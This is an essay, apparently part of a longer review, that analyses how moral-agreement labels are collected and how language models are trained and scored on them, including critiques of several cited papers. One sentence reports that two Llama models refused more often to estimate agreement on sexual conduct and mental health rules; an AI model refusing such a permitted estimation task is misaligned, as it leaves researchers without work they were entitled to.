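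If the serum works, workers vote honestly, but the researcher still has to count their votes to get the vote share. This could be useful for rules about cheating or prejudice, where people may hide their views. People have little reason to lie about a rule for blenders. Their guesses are a problem because they don't know what others think, and paying them for better predictions doesn't give them that knowledge. The serum also can't score a lone guess, because its formula needs the counted shares.

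### When the surprisingly popular answer is right

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) used the same two questions to find correct answers to factual questions. Its rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if another answer got more votes.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous. Suppose 60% would say yes if the true answer were no, and 90% if it were yes. People who know these figures but aren't sure of the answer will predict something between 60% and 90%. The actual count is 60%, lower than predicted, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular.

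Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, the one study with Mechanical Turk workers. In that study, the average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other studies, so the rule had little chance to overturn a majority. People who find the task too hard may predict an even split, and workers guessing moral agreement could do the same.

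The surprisingly popular rule picks an answer rather than estimating a vote share, and that answer can conflict with the majority's view. If 70% of people call the blender rude but the average prediction is 85%, the surprisingly popular answer is "not rude". On a factual question, such as the capital of Pennsylvania, overruling the majority makes sense because a minority may know something the rest don't. For a dataset of moral agreement, the right figure is 70%. The 15-point gap is also worth recording because it measures how far people misjudge one another.

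### Combining a few votes with guesses

A researcher can also use both answers to estimate the vote share itself. In the earlier model, a guess is *a* + *bp* + *cy* plus an error, where *p* is the true share and *y* is the worker's own answer. Polls on a sample of rules, together with both answers from the workers, give estimates of *a*, *b* and *c*. For every other rule, the researcher can then remove the effect of the workers' own views from their average guess:

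$$\hat{p} = \frac{\bar g - a - c\bar y}{b}$$

Here *ḡ* is the average guess and *ȳ* is the share of the workers who agree with the rule. If the remaining errors in the guesses are unrelated to the votes, the researcher can combine the two estimates, weighting each by its precision. The combined estimate is then worth as many votes as the two estimates are worth separately, added together.

The table applies this to an evenly split rule with *a* = 0, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.2. It assumes an individual scatter of 17 points and a shared error of typically 10 points, too high on some rules and too low on others. Dividing by *b* increases these to about 21 and 12.5 points. The table also assumes that a prediction takes about 1.3 times as long as a vote, as it did in the face experiment.

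| Workers giving both answers | Value of their votes | Value of their corrected guesses | Total value in votes | Cost in votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 22 | 23 |
| 50 | 50 | 15 | 65 | 115 |

With five workers, the mixed design costs about a quarter less than the equivalent 15 votes. With ten it breaks even, and with fifty it wastes money, because the workers' shared error keeps their guesses from being worth more than 16 votes. The result depends heavily on how long a guess takes. Collins and colleagues estimate 6.4 seconds for each part of their form, about 3.6 times as long as a vote in the earlier project. If a guess took that long, five workers would cost as much as 23 votes and be worth only 15. However, the table ignores the time saved when a worker who gives both answers reads the rule only once.

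Here, one worker who gives both their own answer and a prediction of other workers' answers provides an estimate about as accurate as counting five votes, with a typical error of 22 points. Reaching even that accuracy requires the worker's own answer and polls on other rules, which are missing when a worker provides only a guess.

If the workers are unrepresentative, the researcher can still use their votes to correct the guesses, but shouldn't average them into the result. In the earlier example about a community of faith, 70% of the public but only half of the workers agreed with the rule, and the workers' mean guess was 66%. Subtracting 0.2 × 50 from 66 and dividing the result by 0.8 gives 70, the percentage of the public that agreed. This works only if the workers' guesses follow public opinion.

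## Language models trained and tested on guessed agreement

A dataset builder can also get estimates of agreement from a language model, which costs far less than hiring workers. Researchers have trained models on workers' guesses, scored other models against those guesses, and compared models with people's counted answers. Only comparisons with counted answers can show how well a model estimates a vote share.

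### The datasets' own models

Forbes and colleagues trained several language models, including BART, T5 and GPT-2 XL, to write rules of thumb. The models all date from 2020 or earlier and are very small by today's standards. The researchers turned each answer on the annotation form into a special word, so a model could read or write "controversial" like any other part of the text.

In one test, a model read a situation, picked the labels and wrote a rule to fit them. In the other, it received labels that a worker had chosen and only had to write the rule. Human judges then labelled the results, and the researchers measured how often these labels matched the intended ones. They ran both tests for complete rules and for actions alone, and included randomly chosen human-written rules as a baseline. These are the scores for agreement:

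| Source of the text | Rules, model picks labels | Rules, labels given | Actions, model picks labels | Actions, labels given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random human rule | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| BART | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| T5 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

When models pick their own labels, the random baseline is closer to an upper limit on their scores than a lower one. Each random rule kept the label a worker had given it, so the baseline's 0.48 is roughly how often a judge and a worker chose the same answer for the same human-written rule. BART scored about the same.

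When the labels were given, the random rule apparently had no connection to them, so its score of 0.41 is roughly chance, and no model scored higher. Asking a model for a controversial rule therefore seems to have had little effect on how much agreement the judges expected. Asking worked better for actions, where BART scored 0.42, compared with 0.28 for chance.

The two baseline scores for rules also suggest that the agreement label carries little information. Two people labelling the same rule matched only seven points more often than chance, compared with 30 points (0.57 and 0.27) for the label of how good or bad an action is. The small difference for rules may be partly noise, since the agreement label for actions has a difference of 27 points.

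Forbes and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to generate rules and labels for 50,000 news headlines. The agreement labels were slightly lower for right-leaning sources, with a correlation of −0.015. Political leaning therefore accounts for about 0.02% of the variation in these labels, far too little to conclude anything about which sources' headlines evoke more widely shared norms.

### Why a classifier can beat a person

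Ziems and colleagues trained two small language models, BERT and ALBERT, to predict the global-consensus label from the text of a rule. BERT's predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the labels and ALBERT's 0.44, compared with 0.17 for humans. Ziems and colleagues conclude that their models match or exceed human performance, which is true for this task, but the labels are workers' guesses of agreement rather than counted votes.

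People are bad at this task because each of them adds individual quirks to the guess. A classifier trained on roughly 90,000 labels averages out most of those quirks. Two workers' labels correlate at 0.17, so the average guess correlates with a single label at √0.17, or 0.41. A classifier that had learned nothing about public opinion except the workers' average guess would therefore beat a human by about as much as BERT did. ALBERT's extra 0.03 could be chance, or it could come from habits of the rules' authors, whose labels it had to reproduce.

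The average guess can still be wrong. In the earlier model with a false consensus effect of 20 points, supporters of an evenly split rule guess 60% on average. A classifier that predicts 60% for such a rule gets the best possible score on supporters' labels but is 10 points above the actual vote share. Training it on more labels from supporters would not correct this error.

The published table also has an error that makes the classifiers look very inaccurate on a different measure. It gives mean squared errors for consensus of 47.7 for BERT, 45.2 for ALBERT and 1.18 for humans. The largest possible squared error is 16 on a five-step scale and 4 on the three classes that remained after Ziems and colleagues merged the rarest labels, so the classifiers' figures must be on another scale.

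The likeliest explanation is that someone multiplied them by 100. The F1 scores in the same table are percentages, and the text of the paper prints ALBERT's correlation for consensus as "44". A rough calculation also supports this. If the labels have variance *v*, a well-fitted classifier and a pair of human raters should have mean squared errors of about

$$(1-r^2)v \quad\text{and}\quad 2(1-r)v$$

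For humans, an error of 1.18 and a correlation of 0.17 imply a variance of 0.71. If ALBERT's error is really 0.452, its correlation of 0.44 implies a variance of 0.56. Merging the lowest labels should reduce the variance somewhat, so the two variances are consistent. But even the corrected errors don't show how much closer the classifiers came than humans did, because 0.452 would apply to three classes and 1.18 probably applies to five.

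### What later systems could do with the label

Delphi's builders trained it on Social Chemistry 101 and four other collections of judgements, including *Moral Stories*, which contains short narratives about norms. But a system can use Social Chemistry 101 without using its agreement labels, and the effect of a bad guess about agreement depends on how the builders use those labels.

Suppose 95% of people find it rude to run a blender at 5am, but the one worker who labelled the rule chose "~50%", meaning "controversial". If a language model's builders ignore the label, the error does no harm, but the model also learns contested rules as if everyone accepted them. If they drop every rule labelled "controversial" or below, they lose the blender rule and about 42,000 others. That loss is tolerable because 243,000 rules remain, but these will include contested rules that a worker mistook for common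 beliefs. If they weight each rule by its label, the model learns less from the blender rule than it should. If they train the model to predict the label, it learns to label the rule controversial.

Ziems and colleagues trained classifiers to predict annotators' guesses of agreement. They hoped that these predictions, combined with predictions of severity, could support a chatbot moderation system sensitive to political differences. Inflated guesses would lead the system to treat some contested rules as nearly universal, and it might then correct chatbots for breaking them.

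### Reading scattered guesses as moral disagreement

Several studies use the labels to measure how much people disagree. *Everyone's Voice Matters*, which tries to predict disagreement from text and demographics, takes the share *r*ₖ of annotators who chose each answer *k* and defines disagreement as

$$d = 1 - \max_k r_k$$

Since the answers here are anticipated-agreement guesses, the score can rank rules in the wrong order. In an invented example, five workers label two rules:

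| Rule | True vote share | Five guesses | Measured disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It's okay to have an abortion | 50% | Five "~50%" | 0 |
| It's rude to run a blender at 5am | 95% | One "~50%", two "~75–90%", two "> 90%" | 0.6 |

The rule that splits the public scores zero because everybody knows that it does.

In the real data, three of five workers labelled "It's okay to have abortion" as controversial, one chose "people occasionally think this" and one chose "common belief". The disagreement score is therefore 0.4. Here the most common answer is a much better sign of moral division than the score.

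The researchers trained a model to predict whether workers disagreed about a rule. It always answered "no" and had a mean squared error of 0.905, which for yes-or-no labels means that workers disagreed on about 90% of the rules. Always answering "yes" would have given an F1 score of 0.95, so the model's F1 score of zero reflects a failure of training and isn't evidence that disagreement is unpredictable.

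Predicting the amount of disagreement went better. From the text alone, the mean squared error was 0.056. Adding one annotator's demographics reduced it to 0.009 but didn't improve the F1 score. The lower error may not be due to the demographics, because this setup also repeats each rule once for every annotator. If copies of the same rule were in both the training and test data, the model could have memorised its score.

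*Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* predicts the answers that annotators would have given to rules they never saw, and describes this as generating their opinions. For both Social Chemistry subsets, it lists the same five answers, from "no one believes" to "universally true", so the predicted answers are also guesses about agreement. The best method was typically off by about 0.65 steps on answers the researchers had held back for testing.

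The researchers also gave ChatGPT examples of one worker's answers and asked it to predict another answer by the same worker. On the rules with five labels, its F1 score was 0.49 with real examples and 0.65 with examples that another algorithm had filled in. Each score is based on only 30 predictions, one per worker, and comes from the best of several prompts, so chance could explain the difference of 0.16. Predicting that a particular worker will answer "common belief" also differs from estimating how common the belief is.

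Lowmanstone and colleagues included both subsets among the 46 datasets in their 2026 follow-up. They gave each annotator a disagreement score, the average share of other annotators who chose a different answer, and interpreted their results as evidence that algorithms are biased towards people with popular opinions. For Social Chemistry 101, however, a high score means that an annotator's guesses about agreement were unusual. If four annotators call a rule a common belief when people are evenly split on it, and the fifth correctly answers "~50%", the fifth gets the highest possible disagreement score for that rule, even if all five hold the same moral views.

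This doesn't threaten the paper's main result, since the two subsets are a small part of the data and the result held when the researchers resampled the dataset families. They left out large language models this time because in preliminary experiments the models were too expensive and no better than the other methods at predicting individual annotators.

### Eleven models and 400 rules

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* asks 11 language models the same question that workers answered. In August 2024, Galarnyk and four co-authors gave the models the 400 rules that have fifty human guesses each. They measured the distance between a model's answer and the most common human answer as the number of steps between them on the five-answer scale. If most workers chose "common belief" for the blender rule and a model answered "universal", the distance is 1.

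They tried three prompts. One listed only the percentages, one added a description of each answer, and one put the descriptions in a table. Averaging the published figures over the four sources of rules gives the following distances for some of the models:

| Model | Percentages only | With descriptions | With a table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 0.85 | 1.43 | 0.51 |
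| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.78 | 1.12 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 2.46 | 1.29 |

Llama-3.1-405B did best on the first prompt, Gemini 1.0 Pro on the second and Arctic on the third. The rules were the same each time, so most of these changes must come from how the models handled the format. Llama-3.1-8B probably did worse with descriptions than a program picking answers at random would have. A ranking from any one prompt is therefore weak evidence of which model best estimates public opinion.

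The comparison should also include a constant guess as a baseline. In *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*, a classifier that predicted the most common label for the same 400 rules got an F1 score of 0.611 with each of three training sets. The identical scores suggest that it gave every rule the same answer. If so, that answer was right for about 73% of the rules. If the misses were mostly by one step, its average distance from the human answer would be around 0.3, smaller than that of all 11 models with every prompt. This estimate depends on a guess about why the scores were identical, which anyone can check in minutes with the public data.

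Using only the most common answer also discards most of the information in fifty guesses. If 26 workers choose "common belief" and 24 choose "controversial", a model that answers "controversial" is counted as wrong by a full step. Two of the Llama models refused to answer more often than the others, mostly on topics such as sexual conduct and mental health, where an estimate of agreement would be especially useful.

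Galarnyk and his co-authors also report that the models' answers were closest to those of younger, higher-income workers. Eight of the 11 models were closest to workers earning $75,000 to $100,000, but the other three, including GPT-4o, were closest to the lowest income group, so the pattern for income is weak. The pattern for age is more consistent, with nine models closest to workers aged 18 to 29, but Forbes and colleagues found that age had no significant effect on workers' guesses for these rules. The models are also similar to one another, so the nine matches are not independent evidence.

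Even a solid pattern would show only that the models' estimates of public opinion resemble young workers' estimates, not that the models share young people's moral views. If older workers knew the public better, the models would be inaccurate for the same reason as the young workers. The solution would then be to match the public's votes more closely, not to match every group's guesses equally.

The models agreed with one another slightly more than the human annotators did. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11 to 0.16, depending on the prompt, while the reported value for humans was just below zero. The paper takes this as a sign that models may restrict minority perceptions. But accurate estimators of a vote share should agree, because it has one correct value, and an alpha of 0.16 is still very low. The worry would be reasonable if the models were giving moral opinions.

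### Models against counted answers

Strimling and colleagues also scored language models against the average ratings of their US participants, who had judged how appropriate everyday behaviours are. The models matched these averages more accurately than nearly every participant did on the scenarios that participant had rated.

A model can outperform almost every individual and still be no more accurate than the average of a few people's ratings. A model with an average error of 0.95 points on the ten-point scale would beat about 96% of participants. Because individual ratings varied widely, the average rating of three random people would do about as well, and the average of five would beat almost everyone.

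The participants also gave their own ratings, so an annotator asked to predict the average could do much better than the participants did. A fair comparison would ask people and models to make the same prediction and score both against a separate group's votes.

Opinion surveys provide more encouraging evidence. Huang, Wu and Wang found that GPT-4o was worth about 58 respondents on US questions. A sample of that size has a typical error of about 7 percentage points on an evenly split question. A worker who knew the true level of agreement would make about the same error by rounding it to one of the five answers in Social Chemistry 101. Few real workers can know the true level for every rule, so a good model's estimate is probably more accurate than a single annotator's guess for questions like those in US surveys.

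It probably does for everyday American norms too, though the evidence is weaker because nobody in that comparison was trying to predict the average. Models have improved a lot since these tests, but better general ability doesn't guarantee better estimates of opinion, and in the survey comparison GPT-4o outperformed the newer but smaller GPT-5 mini.

These comparisons don't justify using a model to answer the "(globally)" question in the Moral Integrity Corpus. Both used American respondents, and polls on familiar US topics are all over the internet, so a model can learn the results during training. Fewer polls have been published on questions such as whether Indonesians mind someone running a blender at 5am. A model could be worth 58 respondents on American attitudes to divorce but only two on the Indonesian question.

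Models could also have something like a false consensus effect, with their estimates of agreement leaning towards their own moral verdicts. Dawes defended projection in people on the grounds that a person's view is evidence about the public they belong to. That defence wouldn't apply to a model, which isn't a member of the public and whose verdicts depend partly on how its developers trained it to answer moral questions.

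A test would ask a model whether each rule is right and, separately, what share of people agree with it, then compare the estimates with counted votes. The rules should have similar vote shares, for example all close to 50%. Otherwise, a tendency to pull estimates towards the middle could hide the effect, because the model would underestimate support for popular rules, which it mostly endorses, and overestimate support for unpopular ones. With 100 rules that the model endorses and 100 that it rejects, fifty votes on each rule, and a standard deviation of 10 points in the model's own errors, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 2 points. That is small enough to detect an effect half the size of those in most of the experiments with people.
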